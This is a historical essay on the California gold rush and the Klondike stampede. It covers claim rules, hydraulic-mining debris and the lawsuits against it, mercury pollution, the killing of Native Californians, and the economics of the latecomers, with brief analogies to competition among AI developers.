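In ordinary property law, an owner can lose land he neglects, but only if someone else occupies it and he takes no steps to remove them. The mining codes were much stricter. A miner who came back to find a stranger on his claim had to show both that he had been there first and that he had obeyed the district's work rules to recover it.

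Suppose a miner expects to dig another $500 of gold from his claim, but heavy rain has loosened the sides of the hole, and he thinks it will be eight days before it is safe again. If the claim were secure, waiting would cost him little more than his food, because the gold would still be there. Under a rule that let others take a claim left unworked for five days, he could lose the whole $500 by waiting. His code might allow a reasonable excuse, but he would have to persuade other miners, some of whom might want the claim themselves.

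Miners could stop work without risking their claims when the rules let everybody stop. The 1856 code of the Kelsey district required no work between 1 July and 1 November, when water was short, and nobody could jump a claim during those months. The winter break at Gold Mountain worked in the same way. Both breaks covered seasons when mining was difficult anyway, so they were not safety rules, but they show that miners could agree to pause together when it suited them.

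An AI developer that delays a release keeps its model, so it does not face forfeiture in this sense. It may still lose customers or its technical lead to a rival that did not wait. The delay would hurt it much less if all its rivals delayed too.

The work requirement kept people from holding ground idle in the hope of selling it later, and it gave latecomers a chance. In 1853 a miner named James Carson complained that most camps now let men buy as many claims as they wanted. He wrote that new arrivals found all the ground taken and had to work for wages.

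### Whom the miners kept out

The rules helped latecomers only if the majority accepted them as miners. Americans drove Native Americans, Spanish speakers and Chinese miners off the diggings by force, and individual Americans stole their claims. McDowell calls this the one huge exception to the rule that no group could keep a gold field to itself. Only eight of the 52 early codes restricted foreigners, so much of the exclusion must have happened without a written rule.

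The state also intervened in April 1850, when California's legislature imposed a licence fee of $20 a month on every miner who was not a citizen. The fee equalled two days' earnings at the average of $10 a day, but it could take a much larger share of a miner's income in a bad month. Merchants and newspaper editors protested. The legislature repealed the fee in 1851 according to Clay and Wright, or in 1850 according to Umbeck. It brought the fee back in 1852 at a lower rate, which Umbeck gives as $3 a month. Clay and Wright see the episode as a sign that mining policy served both the miners and others who stood to gain from more mining, such as merchants.

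This history is awkward for Zerbe and Anderson's account and fits Umbeck's better, because the miners' shared belief in equality did not extend to other ethnic groups. Americans settled matters among themselves by votes and juries, but force largely decided who could take part. The same thing happened in 1988 at Mount Kare in Papua New Guinea, where the two main ethnic groups fought two battles with bows and arrows, although the diggings were otherwise fairly orderly.

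### How peaceful and productive the system was

In the summer of 1848, Mason was surprised to find hardly any crime in the diggings, even though thousands of strangers were hunting for gold there with almost no government. Lavoie writes in *A Court of the People* that miners seldom broke their codes and that few guns reached the mines, because most men left them in San Francisco to lighten their loads. Umbeck says that nearly every miner carried a gun, which would make the peace more impressive.

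Mining regions could be violent even when miners settled claims peacefully. In *The Wild West is Wild*, Couttenier, Grosjean and Sangnier compared American counties where people found minerals before formal institutions existed with counties where the institutions came first. The counties where the minerals came first had more homicides per head, and the difference has lasted to the present day. In an earlier draft, Couttenier and colleagues (2013) noted that the effect was specific to violent crime, which suggested to them that people had created private rules about property. Bérard, in *Once upon a time in the Wild West*, adds that the research shows a benefit only from institutions in place before violence became normal.

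When Congress acted, it largely accepted what the miners had done. In 1865 Senator John Sherman proposed auctioning the public mineral lands. Montana's legislature protested that this would leave poor miners at the mercy of speculators, and Senator William Stewart of Nevada argued for letting miners acquire title to their own claims, as Limbaugh describes. The law of 1866 opened the mineral lands to citizens and to immigrants who intended to become citizens. A miner could file a claim under the local rules and, if nobody objected within 90 days, buy the land for $5 an acre plus the cost of a survey. Further laws in 1870 and 1872 confirmed the system, and the government gave up hope of earning much from mining on public land.

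By 1867 miners had taken full title to only four claims, though Stewart had told Congress that poor miners would prize it above everything else. Umbeck concludes that they already felt secure. That may be true of the late 1860s, but the four claims are weak evidence about 1850, when the ground was far more crowded and claims changed hands much faster.

The best argument for this system is the innovation that Clay and Wright find in American mining. In the winter of 1849–50 Californian miners began using the long tom, a larger version of the cradle that three to six men worked with a constant stream of water. The sluice, a long trough that caught finer gold, followed within a year. Prospectors from California later found silver in Nevada, where a German engineer invented a way of replacing ore with a frame of heavy timbers in 1860. The frame held up the rock better and let miners work much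 larger underground deposits. By 1884 the United States had overtaken Chile as the world's leading copper producer.

The government helped the industry by funding geological surveys, and from 1879 the United States Geological Survey published maps and studies that any mining company could use. It is hard to tell how much of the industry's success came from the surveys, how much from the miners' rules, and how much from an economy that was already inventive in the 1850s. The industry's loose system of claims was also costly. Clay and Wright describe overlapping claims, nuisance suits and exorbitant legal fees that continued for the rest of the century, along with extensive damage to the environment.

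## Harm to people outside the California rush, and how long the law took

Farmers and townspeople in the Sacramento Valley had no say in the miners' rules, and they lost land and buildings to gravel that upstream mines washed into the rivers. They did not get an effective court order against the dumping until 1884. Native Californians suffered far worse. Their population fell by about four-fifths in a generation, and the state paid for some of the killing.

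### Washing away the hills

Much of California's loose gold lay in the beds of ancient rivers, under gravel hundreds of feet deep in places. Each cubic yard held too little gold to pay for shovelling it, so in the 1850s miners began to use hydraulic mining. They piped water from higher ground and aimed a jet of it at a hillside until the bank collapsed. The same water carried the gravel through sluices, which caught the gold, and swept everything else into the nearest stream.

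*Woodruff v. North Bloomfield Gravel Mining Co.*, the U.S. Circuit Court ruling for the District of California that later stopped most hydraulic mining, describes the method. In 1855 miners used a canvas or rubber hose with a nozzle no more than an inch wide. By the 1880s the nozzles were four to nine inches wide. One eight-inch nozzle at the North Bloomfield company's mine discharged 185,000 cubic feet of water an hour, at a speed of about a hundred miles an hour. Crews first broke up hardened gravel with up to twenty tons of powder in a single blast. Some mines ran day and night under electric lights.

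Hydraulic mines in the northern Sierra Nevada processed more than 1.5 billion cubic yards of gravel from the 1850s to the 1880s, according to the US Geological Survey's *Mercury Contamination from Historical Gold Mining in California* (2005). That is enough to cover San Francisco to a depth of about thirty feet.

### Buried farms and rising rivers

The heavier gravel settled in the mountain canyons until a flood moved it. *Hydraulic-Mining Debris in the Sierra Nevada* (Gilbert, 1917) reports that valley landowners first became alarmed in 1862, when a great flood brought down several years' worth of gravel at once.

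The worst damage was along the Yuba River, which leaves the foothills and crosses twelve miles of the valley to Marysville. The river once ran between banks 15 to 20 feet high, with some of the best farms in the state on either side. By 1884 debris had filled the channel and buried more than 15,000 acres. A former state senator, Dr Teegarden, owned 1,275 acres there. Sand three to five feet deep covered all but 75 of them, and nobody compensated him.

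Marysville began building levees in about 1868. But the debris kept coming, and the river bed between the levees rose until it was higher than the land outside. In 1875 a levee broke and the city flooded for the first time, although there was much less water in the valley than in 1862. River water also seeped into basements, and their owners had to abandon them. By the 1880s residents were paying 2 to 7 per cent of their property's assessed value in tax each year, much of it for levees.

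Farther downstream, the debris raised the low-water level of the Sacramento River at Sacramento by six feet between 1849 and 1881. Steamboats had to give up one of their main channels. Gilbert later estimated that more than 1.1 billion cubic yards of sediment had settled in San Francisco Bay and the bays connected to it since the discovery of gold, though that total includes soil washed from farms and other land.

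The mining companies argued that the valley's residents had made the floods worse by planning their levees badly. The circuit court agreed that the residents had probably not always chosen the wisest plan, and Gilbert could not separate the effect of the debris on floods from the effect of levees that farmers had built to reclaim low land. But several feet of gravel ends farming on the land for good, whereas a farmer can replant after a flood of clean water drains away.

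### Why the miners had little reason to stop

A miner who dug under a steep bank risked being crushed himself, so he had a strong reason to prop up the bank or dig somewhere else. Owners of underground mines also had a good deal to lose from a collapse. In Cole and Ostrom's volume, Clay and Wright note that mining companies prized workers from Cornwall, in part because they knew how to brace a shaft with timber against falling rock.

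Hydraulic companies had much less reason to hold back their gravel. Suppose washing away a hillside costs a company $80,000 and yields $100,000 of gold, but the debris buries $50,000 worth of farmland. The company makes $20,000, while Californians as a whole are $30,000 poorer. Unless the company has to pay for the land, it will go ahead even if it fully understands the damage.

AI developers would likewise bear only part of the harm from most accidents, but a catastrophe could kill them along with everyone else.

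### Mercury

Miners also left behind mercury, which is poisonous. Mercury binds to gold and sinks, so it helped sluices catch fine gold that the water would have carried off. According to the USGS, miners put several hundred pounds of it into a typical hydraulic sluice at the start of a season and added more every few weeks. Fast-moving gravel broke the mercury into droplets, and some floated as far as twenty miles downstream. A typical sluice probably lost several hundred pounds in a season. California's placer mines lost an estimated ten million pounds in total, at least four-fifths of it in the Sierra Nevada.

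Bacteria turn some of this mercury into methylmercury, which damages the nervous system and is most dangerous to fetuses and young children. Its concentration rises as much as tenfold with each step up the food chain, so bass can be unsafe to eat even when the water in their reservoir is safe to drink. By October 2005 California had issued warnings about eating fish from about twenty bodies of water, although mercury mines, not gold mines, had polluted some of them. The USGS reports in *Legacy Mercury Contamination from Historical Gold Mining* that sediment from hydraulic mines carried mercury to San Francisco Bay.

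The miners knew they were losing mercury because they had to keep buying more, but they could not have known that bacteria would convert it into methylmercury. The farmers could see the gravel on their fields, and the court order they eventually won covered debris, not mercury. Companies that dredged river gravel for gold kept using mercury widely until the early 1960s.

### Why the early lawsuits failed

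Burying a neighbour's farm was already unlawful in the 1850s, but the difficulty was finding someone to sue. California had adopted the English common law in 1850, and one of the common law's oldest principles is that people must not use their property in a way that damages someone else's.

By 1862 at least 10,000 miners were working along the Yuba and its tributaries, and one witness put the number at 30,000. They were up to 75 miles from the farms, and most moved often. Gravel from hundreds of mines mixed together long before it reached the valley, so a farmer could not show whose gravel had buried his land. If he sued one miner for damages, he could expect only a token sum. To protect his land completely, he would have had to sue every miner on the river, one at a time.

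Each victim also had a reason to let someone else sue, since a court order protecting one farm would protect the others too. Edwards Woodruff, the named plaintiff in the case that eventually won, was part-owner of a block of shops that had cost at least $40,000 and of nearly 1,700 acres of farmland. The circuit court thought he would have been better off losing all of it than paying for the case alone.

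In January 1877, a landowner named Keyes filed a suit over mining debris, the first to reach the California Supreme Court. He won at trial, but the Supreme Court reversed the judgment in 1879, ruling that he could not sue several independent mines together. It did not decide whether the mines had done anything wrong.

The city of Marysville sued that September, and a local judge, Keyser, ordered the mines to stop until the trial. The North Bloomfield company then pointed out that Keyser owned two lots in Yuba City, beside a river that the debris was filling. In July 1881 the state Supreme Court agreed that this gave him an interest in the outcome and took him off the case, reasoning that could also disqualify other judges with property near the damage.

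Meanwhile, the state tried to hold the debris back. Under an 1880 law, it built a two-mile brushwood dam across the Yuba River. The first ordinary flood broke the dam in three places, and much of the rest burned in the dry season. A dam on the Bear River also failed. The two dams and their levees cost more than $500,000, and the courts later struck down the special tax that had helped pay for such work.

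The mining companies and other miners also spent about $85,000 on a levee south of the Yuba. The North Bloomfield company built a fifty-foot-high dam below its mine, but debris filled it and went over the top.

### How the farmers won

By the early 1880s fewer companies controlled the industry, so the farmers had a manageable number to sue. Residents of four or five valley counties had formed an Anti-Debris Association to pay for lawsuits, and the counties themselves contributed. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Turning Water to Gold*, the Central Pacific Railroad also backed the farmers, because it owned a lot of valley land and wanted to keep mud off its tracks. The miners formed their own association and, according to Malakoff Diggins State Park's *Sawyer Decision*, threatened to boycott valley businesses.

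The farmers' association chose a plaintiff who could sue in federal court. Woodruff owned property around Marysville but lived in New York, and federal courts can hear disputes between citizens of different states. His case went to a federal court in San Francisco in the autumn of 1882. He asked the court to stop future dumping but sought no damages for past dumping, so he did not have to prove how much of the gravel on his land had come from each mine.

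Early on 18 June 1883, while the case was pending, the English Dam gave way. It belonged to one of the defendants, stood more than 130 feet high and held back a mountain reservoir. The water travelled 85 miles in about ten hours and broke a levee near Marysville in three places. According to Malakoff Diggins State Park, the dam had been inspected only days earlier.

The failure hurt the companies' case, because they were asking to keep mining while a new 150-foot dam held back the debris. Most of the engineers who testified thought such a dam could work with enough money. But some experienced engineers disagreed, and every dam so far had failed. The judges refused to make people live below another experimental dam.

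Lorenzo Sawyer and Matthew Deady, the two judges, had toured the mines and the damaged valley with both sides' representatives. They also rejected the companies' other defences:

- The companies argued that Congress and the state legislature had encouraged mining and so must have accepted the dumping. Sawyer answered that only an express law could authorise such a nuisance, and that a law allowing this one would be unconstitutional.
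- They claimed to have gained a right to dump by doing it openly for more than five years. Sawyer held that no length of time could create a right to maintain a public nuisance.
- They relied on the customs of miners, which both the state and Congress had recognised. Sawyer held that these customs settled disputes among miners over claims and gave them no rights over farms in the valley.

On 7 January 1884 the court permanently forbade the companies to dump debris into the Yuba or its tributaries. The companies could ask the court to change the order if someone later built safe and effective works.

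Sawyer would not consider whether the mines were worth more to California than the farms, so the court could have destroyed the more valuable industry. But if the gold was worth enough, the companies could in principle have bought the right to bury the land. An Army engineer had suggested buying low-lying land in the valley and letting the debris settle there, and the court noted that people seemed to think this too expensive. That is some evidence that the gold was not worth enough to pay for the damage, though buying land from so many owners would have been difficult in any case.

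Later that year, the California Supreme Court was even stricter in a similar case about the American River. The trial judge had promised to lift his order if the company held back the heavier debris. The Supreme Court ruled that the promise was a mistake and the order had to be final.

### Making the order stick

The injunction was fairly easy to enforce, because an inspector could see whether a mine was still putting gravel into the creek. Within months the North Bloomfield company was tunneling into its gravel and using a water jet to wash away what fell near the entrance. The company called this "drift mining" and said the injunction did not apply, but a court official investigated and found that debris was still going into the creek.

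In *In re North Bloomfield Gravel Min. Co.* (1886), the same court fined the company $1,500 for contempt and gave the money to Woodruff's side to help cover the cost of collecting evidence. Sawyer explained that the company could use any method it liked if it kept its waste out of the streams. The fine was small for such a large mine. Sawyer said he was being lenient because this was the court's first case of its kind, and that he would enforce the order with every legal penalty if necessary.

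Congress replaced this case-by-case enforcement with a permit system in 1893. *An act to create the California Debris Commission and regulate hydraulic mining*, usually called the Caminetti Act after its sponsor, a California congressman, put three Army engineers in charge of hydraulic mining in the Sacramento and San Joaquin river systems. A mine owner had to apply to them for permission, and farmers could submit evidence against the application. If the engineers approved it, the owner had to build dams or other works at his own expense and pass an inspection before he started, and he could never wash out more debris than the works could hold. Mining without permission in a way that damaged the navigable rivers could bring a fine of up to $5,000 or a year in prison.

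| Year | Event | Years since 1855 |
|---|---|---|
| 1855 | Miners are already using hydraulic hoses | 0 |
| 1862 | A great flood alarms valley landowners | 7 |
| 1868 | Marysville starts building levees | 13 |
| 1877 | Keyes sues | 22 |
| 1884 | Sawyer issues the injunction | 29 |
| 1886 | The court fines the North Bloomfield company | 31 |
| 1893 | Congress requires permits | 38 |

An effective limit therefore came at least 29 years after the first hydraulic mines. Keyes filed his suit only seven years before the injunction. For fifteen years before the suit, landowners who knew about the danger mostly built levees and asked politicians for help. The limit did not cover the whole state, and hydraulic mining continued in the Klamath-Trinity Mountains, in the north-west, until the 1950s, according to the USGS.

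The Caminetti Act was supposed to let hydraulic mining resume safely, but Gilbert found that little mining restarted. There were few places to store debris cheaply, and the gravel contained too little gold to pay for holding the debris back. In 1904 the California Miners' Association complained that property worth more than $100 million had been idle since 1884. If Gilbert was right, much of that property had been valuable only because other people were paying for the waste. Gilbert also suspected some illegal mining because he met with secrecy in a few places during his fieldwork, mostly between 1905 and 1908.

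### The killing and dispossession of Native Californians

Unlike the farmers, Native Californians could not effectively vote, raise taxes or sue. The state eventually restrained the mines, but it also helped to organise the violence against Native Californians.

In *An American Genocide* (2016), the historian Benjamin Madley estimates that California's Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in 1870. The population had already fallen by about half under Spanish and Mexican rule. Madley listed each killing he found in newspapers, letters, and military and government records, and concluded that non-Natives killed at least 9,492 to 16,094 Native Californians between 1846 and 1873. The range is wide because reports of the same attack often disagreed about the number of dead.

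Direct killing thus accounts for roughly a tenth of the fall in population. Disease and hunger killed many more, and fewer children were born. But these causes were connected to the violence. Settlers drove people away from the acorns, game and fish they lived on, and mining waste ruined salmon streams. When hungry people took cattle, settlers used it as a pretext for another attack.

White newcomers, who had to dig for themselves, resented the cheap Native labour that ranchers used in the mines. In the spring of 1849 a party of miners from Oregon attacked Native people near Coloma, where the rush had begun, in revenge for the deaths of several Oregonians. The miners killed some people in the village and others after taking them prisoner. Within a few years such attacks had driven most Native miners from the diggings.

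In April 1850, before California joined the Union, its legislature gave employers another way to get Native labour by passing An Act for the Government and Protection of Indians. If a white citizen complained, a justice of the peace could declare a Native person a vagrant and hire him out to the highest bidder for up to four months. White people could also get legal custody of Native children and keep their earnings until boys turned eighteen and girls fifteen. An 1860 amendment let employers hold some men until they were thirty. Kidnappers sold children into this system, sometimes after killing their parents. In 1863, the legislature repealed the provisions for holding children and adults in this way.

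The 1850 law also barred courts from convicting a white man on the testimony of an Indian, which protected white killers when the only surviving witnesses were Native.

California also paid for part of the violence. Madley counts 24 militia expeditions between 1850 and 1861, which killed at least 1,340 people. The legislature authorised up to $1.51 million for such campaigns, and Congress later reimbursed much of the cost. In 1859 the governor commissioned Walter Jarboe to lead a company of volunteers against the Yuki and their neighbours in northern California. Jarboe reported killing 283 people in under five months and billed the state about $11,000. By Madley's count, the US Army killed at least another 1,680 Native Californians, and vigilantes and other civilians killed at least 6,460.

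Jarboe's company fought for ranchers in an area with little gold, so the rush did not directly cause every death in Madley's count. It did, however, bring the settlers and create the market for their cattle.

### What historians dispute

Historians disagree about the number of killings. Sherburne Cook, whose work underlies most estimates of the Native population, earlier estimated about 4,500 violent deaths. Madley's higher figure comes partly from a longer search, but also from reports by men who might have exaggerated their victories or concealed a massacre. His lower figure is safer to use, though even that probably omits many unrecorded killings.

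They also disagree about the word genocide. The United Nations convention of 1948 defines it as certain acts, including killing, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Madley argues that California meets this definition, as does Brendan Lindsay in *Murder State* (2012). Both point to repeated massacres of women and children, public money for the campaigns, and officials who spoke openly of extermination. In January 1851 Governor Peter Burnett told the legislature to expect a war of extermination "until the Indian race becomes extinct".

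In *Ethnic Cleansing and the Indian* (2014), Gary Clayton Anderson prefers the term in his title. He argues that American policy aimed mainly to take Native land and move the people off it, and that the federal government's creation of reservations is hard to reconcile with a plan to destroy them. Burnett's words can also be read in more than one way, since he presented extermination as inevitable and said he regretted it.

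The case for calling the killings genocide is strongest for particular campaigns, such as Jarboe's, where the state kept paying men who reported killing far more people than they captured or than they lost from their own ranks. It is harder to show a single intention behind everything that settlers, the state and the federal government did over 27 years, but the UN definition does not require one. Governor Gavin Newsom used the word genocide when he apologised on the state's behalf in 2019. Using Anderson's term instead would not make the state any less involved, because the public payments are not in dispute.

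Native Californians also lost nearly all their land without a valid treaty. In 1851 and 1852 federal officials negotiated eighteen treaties that would have reserved about 7.5 million acres for them, roughly a fourteenth of the state. California's politicians objected, partly because some of the land might contain gold. The US Senate rejected the treaties in a secret session in 1852 and kept them sealed until 1905. In 1944 a federal court awarded $17 million for the promised land, then deducted $12 million for what the government had already spent on Native Californians.

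## The Klondike, 1896–1899: most arrived after the creeks were claimed

Most people who joined the Klondike rush arrived in the summer of 1898, nearly two years after the first find. By then, other miners held almost every creek with enough gold to be worth mining. The forty-niners had also come too late for California's easiest gold, but they could still find ground to dig.

### Three waves

On 16 August 1896 George Carmack, an American, and two Tagish men, Skookum Jim and Tagish Charlie, found gold on a stream that runs into the Klondike River. Miners soon renamed the stream Bonanza Creek. Accounts differ on which of the three saw the gold first, but Carmack staked the discovery claim the next day and went to the mining town of Forty Mile to record it. *The Chilkoot Pass and the Great Gold Rush of 1898* (Friesen, 1981) describes how the miners there ignored him until he emptied a rifle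 cartridge full of gold onto a saloon counter.

Prospectors had worked the Yukon valley since the 1870s, so experienced men were nearby. Within two weeks they had staked about 200 claims on Bonanza Creek, including some for friends who were not in the country. By November there were nearly 500 claims.

Living nearby did not always secure a good claim. Robert Henderson had prospected the area for two years, and his tip had sent Carmack looking there. Nobody told Henderson about the find, so he kept digging on a neighbouring creek while others staked Bonanza, and he ended up with one ordinary claim. He later insisted that Carmack had promised to tell him, but he had offended Carmack's party by objecting to Native men staking claims on his creek.

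Early in 1897, about 3,000 more people came from Alaska and British Columbia, some by dog sled in midwinter. Together with the local miners, they claimed nearly all the paying ground. The third wave was about ten times as large as this second one.

| Date | Event | Months since the find |
|---|---|---|
| August 1896 | Carmack's party finds gold | 0 |
| September 1896 | Local miners hold about 200 claims | 1 |
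| Early 1897 | About 3,000 people come from Alaska and British Columbia | About 6 |
| July 1897 | The first large shipments of gold reach San Francisco and Seattle | 11 |
| May 1898 | The ice breaks and some 7,000 boats set off for the goldfield | 21 |
| Summer 1898 | Most of the third wave, about 30,000 people, arrives | 22 or more |
| Summer 1899 | Many leave for Nome, Alaska | About 36 |

William Ogilvie, a Canadian government surveyor who was in the district when the rush began, reported to Ottawa that the claims on the Klondike and its creeks would need at least 2,000 men to work them properly. By that estimate, the second wave alone supplied enough men. His figure was a minimum, and it came before miners discovered gold on the hilltops in late 1897, so the field could use more people than he thought, but hardly fifteen times as many.

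### Why people still went

Ice closed the Yukon River all winter, so the first successful miners could not leave until June 1897. About 80 of them carried out three tons of gold. One of their ships, the *Excelsior*, docked in San Francisco in mid-July, and another, the *Portland*, reached Seattle on 17 July. The *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* had sent reporters out on a tug to meet the *Portland*, and it ran the headline "Sixty-Eight Rich Men". Within ten days 1,500 people had left Seattle for the goldfield. The city's mayor, W. D. Wood, who was in San Francisco, resigned and went north without going home first.

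The passengers were a poor guide to anyone else's chances, because a ship full of men carrying gold leaves out those who found none. Most of the passengers had also been in the Yukon before the find.

The news also came when many Americans had little to lose, during a long depression that followed the financial panic of 1893. Yukon News' *How the Yukon saved the economy* cites research by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that ranks the crisis as the worst in American history apart from the Great Depression. According to the National Park Service's *Hard Drive to the Klondike*, a history of Seattle's part in the rush, a typical worker earned about $14 for 78 hours of work in 1897, while an ounce of gold was worth $16. Low earnings at home make a rush larger. In the invented goldfield of the first section, halving what diggers could earn elsewhere would double the number who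 came, from 2,000 to 4,000.

Merchants then spent money to keep people coming. At first only one of the big railways sent Klondike passengers through Seattle, so in August 1897 the city's Chamber of Commerce set up a Bureau of Information under Erastus Brainerd, a former newspaper editor. Local businesses paid for it. The National Park Service describes his methods:

- He bought advertisements in national magazines and encouraged the *Post-Intelligencer* to print 212,000 copies of a special Klondike edition. He sent more than 70,000 of them to postmasters around the country to hand out.
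- He asked employers, ministers and teachers to get people to write to friends and newspapers elsewhere in praise of Seattle. The bureau supplied the facts and the postage, and the letters were supposed to look spontaneous.
- He wrote a circular that looked like a government publication and persuaded Washington's secretary of state to sign it. It made the journey sound safe, though it did advise people not to set out with less than $500. Several European countries reprinted it.

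All this cost less than $10,000. It is hard to say how many people went to the Klondike because of Brainerd, since he was mainly trying to take customers from other ports and the stampede was already six weeks old when he started. He seems to have believed at least some of what he wrote, because he went to the Klondike himself in 1898. He came back the next year without a fortune.

Tacoma, Seattle's neighbour and rival, was more cautious. Two days after the *Portland* docked, the *Tacoma Daily News* advised that "careful people who are making a living will stay where they are". Tacoma's population grew by 5 per cent in the 1890s and Seattle's by 88 per cent. Honesty may not be why Tacoma lost the trade. The city had other problems, including a disputed election that had left it with two mayors, and Vancouver grew by 97 per cent even though its main newspaper printed an even blunter warning.

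### What a careful reader could have known in 1897

The historian Dianne Newell traces news of the region from early frontier prospecting to 1898 in *The Importance of Information and Misinformation in the Making of the Klondike Gold Rush* (1987), and examines the news's quality and speed. Citing her study, the National Park Service reports that Canadian journals carried few if any articles about the rush in the autumn of 1897. Canada owned the goldfield, and its government had Ogilvie's reports, but most prospective miners were Americans, and much of what they read came from newspapers and merchants who gained from the excitement.

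The guidebooks, which publishers rushed out within weeks, were worse. Friesen describes one, the Conkey Company's "official" guide, as a collection of undocumented clippings and interviews taken out of context. One clipping was a story about men who had panned $2,000 in a cabin in less than a day. *Getting There*, a history of the routes, adds that it was difficult to stop false information or warn people in time.

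Still, warnings were in print from the first weeks. On 28 July 1897 the *Vancouver News-Advertiser* wrote that only one in a hundred who went could expect a big result. In August the *Illustrated London News* pointed out that people were giving up safe homes and trades at a certain loss, and the magazine *Punch* published a cartoon of dying miners crawling towards a nugget guarded by the Angel of Death. Joe Ladue, a trader from the Yukon, described the cold and the exhausting work of thawing frozen gravel, and advised people to wait until the spring of 1898. His advice is more credible because he was selling building lots in Dawson, the new town beside the goldfield, and stood to profit from every newcomer.

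These warnings were mostly about hardship and long odds, but readers could have worked out from the dates that they would also arrive late, which mattered more. Experienced miners had been on the spot since August 1896. Anyone who left home in August 1897 would probably not get through before the river froze in October, and would then have to wait until the following June. He would be competing for a few short creeks with people who had started almost two years earlier. One Canadian publication told readers they had plenty of time because "the gold won't run away", even though other people were claiming the ground.

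No reader could have known how many others were going, and official help came too late. The US Department of Labor sent Samuel Dunham to investigate the region. His first report, *The Alaskan Gold Fields and the Opportunities They Offer for Capital and Labor*, covered the period up to 8 January 1898, but the department did not publish it until May, when thousands of people were already building boats at the head of the Yukon.

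### The journey

Travellers with money could go by sea to St. Michael, on the Alaskan coast, and then take a steamer 1,700 miles up the Yukon River. About 1,800 people tried this in 1897. Only 43 reached the Klondike before the river froze, and 35 of them had to turn back because they had thrown away their equipment to get there in time.

Most people sailed from Seattle or another Pacific port to Skagway or Dyea, in southern Alaska, and crossed the mountains by the White Pass or the Chilkoot Pass. The lakes where the river journey began were only about 35 miles from the sea. But Canadian police required each person to bring a year's food, and with tools and a tent the load came to about a ton. A man could carry about 65 pounds at a time, so he had to make about thirty trips. According to the National Park Service's *What Was the Klondike Gold Rush?*, moving the load took three months on average.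 More than 3,000 pack animals died on the White Pass trail. An avalanche near the Chilkoot Pass killed more than 60 people on 3 April 1898.

At the lakes the travellers cut down trees, built boats and waited for the thaw. They then had about 560 miles of river to travel, including rapids that wrecked many boats in the first days.

Other routes were worse. Merchants in Edmonton advertised theirs as the back door to the Klondike, but of about 1,660 people who set out from there, only 685 arrived, some after eighteen months. Some 3,500 people tried to reach the interior from Valdez, in Alaska, by crossing a glacier, and about 200 got over it.

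Most of these people gained very little by hurrying. Someone who hauled his last load to the lakes by January had to wait for the same thaw as someone who finished in April, and both were more than a year too late for the best creeks. They took the risks of a winter crossing because they believed a few weeks would matter. An AI company could make the same mistake if it cut its tests short to beat a rival to a lead that was already out of reach, or that was worth much less than the company thought.

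### How many went, and how many found gold

Nearly every account says that 100,000 people set out for the Klondike. The National Park Service traces the figure to an 1898 Seattle trade paper and to the historian Pierre Berton's book *The Klondike Fever*, and notes that neither explains where the number came from. The trade paper's readers were the merchants who had paid for Seattle's advertising, so it had a reason to print a high figure, and the true one could be much lower.

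The number who arrived is better supported. University of Washington Libraries' *The Klondike Gold Rush* gives 30,000, and Berton estimates 30,000 to 40,000. The 7,124 boats that left the lakes in May 1898 would have carried about 28,500 people at four per boat, which is consistent with these estimates.

| Group | Usual estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Set out | 100,000 | Nobody has explained where it came from |
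| Reached the Klondike | 30,000–40,000 | May include people who came before the stampede |
| Looked for gold | 15,000–20,000 | Far above the 5,000 or so at work in mid-1898 |
| Found gold | 4,000 at most | No count of individual miners' finds |
| Became rich | A few hundred | No fixed meaning of "rich" |

The last three estimates are also Berton's. The count of people at work comes from the National Park Service, which puts 18,000 people in Dawson in midsummer 1898 and a little over 5,000 in the diggings. That count need not conflict with Berton's estimates, since many people searched for a few weeks and gave up. If Berton is roughly right, about one arrival in ten found gold and one in a hundred became rich, so the Vancouver newspaper's guess was a good one.

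### Did the stampeders lose money?

The University of Washington Libraries put the average cost of the trip at $1,200, more than a year and a half's pay at $14 a week. That may be a little high, because the National Park Service mentions $1,000 as the most that some people spent on supplies and transport, though its figure might leave out customs duties and the cost of living in Dawson.

The Canadian Encyclopedia estimates that gold seekers together spent about $50 million reaching the Klondike, roughly the value of all the gold miners dug there in the first five years. This is broadly consistent with the other figures. Thirty thousand arrivals at $1,200 each would have spent $36 million, which leaves $14 million, or $200 each, for 70,000 people who turned back.

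So the stampeders would have needed all the gold just to break even, and they plainly did not get it, because the richest claims belonged to people who came in the first two waves. If they got half, through wages, purchased claims and finds of their own, they took in $25 million and spent $50 million. A year away from work would have cost 30,000 people another $22 million at ordinary wages, though less if many of them had no job to leave. Part of the $50 million bought food they would have needed at home anyway, but food would have to be half of their spending to reduce the loss to the missing wages alone. The totals are rough, but only a very large error would turn this loss into a profit.

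Much of the money went to shopkeepers. The National Park Service's *Klondike Gold Rush* puts Seattle's sales of outfits at $25 million by early 1898. The University of Washington Libraries state that Seattle businesses made just over $1 million from supplies, which is consistent with the larger figure only if the $1 million is profit. The amount of money passing through the city's banks had more than quadrupled by 1900. As in California, we can't tell from these totals how a typical shop did.

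### Dawson and the move to Nome

A newcomer in 1898 could buy a claim if he was rich. An untested one on a good creek cost about $5,000, and one with proven gold could cost ten times that. He could also stake unclaimed ground farther away. Miners had recorded almost 10,000 claims by July 1898, most of them on ground that nobody had yet shown to be worth digging.

Many people looked for work instead. Some mine owners paid wages, and others offered a "lay," which gave the worker a share of the gold he dug. *Lays vs. Wages* (Allen 2007) links the choice between the two to the severe climate. Estimates of daily pay run from $1 to $15. The higher figure was several times what most men earned at home, but an egg from the first deliveries of spring 1898 cost $3 in Dawson.

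John Nordstrom, a Swedish immigrant, took odd jobs for two years before he found gold. Another miner disputed his claim, so Nordstrom sold it and returned to Seattle in 1899 with $13,000. He put $4,000 of it into a shoe shop that grew into a department store chain. Many other stampeders had started for home by August 1898, most of them with no money left.

Others stayed until they heard about gold at Nome, on the west coast of Alaska. The Canadian Encyclopedia dates the end of the Klondike stampede to the summer of 1898 and attributes it partly to this news, but most accounts put the main departure in 1899, when much of Dawson's population left for Nome. According to the University of Washington Libraries, most of them missed out again. Seattle's merchants sold supplies for that rush too.

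## How Canada policed and taxed the Klondike

Most of the people who reached the Klondike in 1898 had spent their savings on the journey and found no good ground left to dig, and food had run short the winter before. Yet Dawson had little violence, and nobody starved. One reason is that Canada had police in the Yukon before anyone found the gold, whereas California had almost no government in 1848.

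### Police before the gold

In 1894, church and business leaders asked the Canadian government to control the whisky trade at Forty Mile, collect customs duties, and protect Native people. The surveyor William Ogilvie warned that the United States might take over the region if Canada did not govern it. Inspector Charles Constantine of the North-West Mounted Police, the federal force that patrolled the western prairies, arrived in July 1895 with a detachment of twenty.

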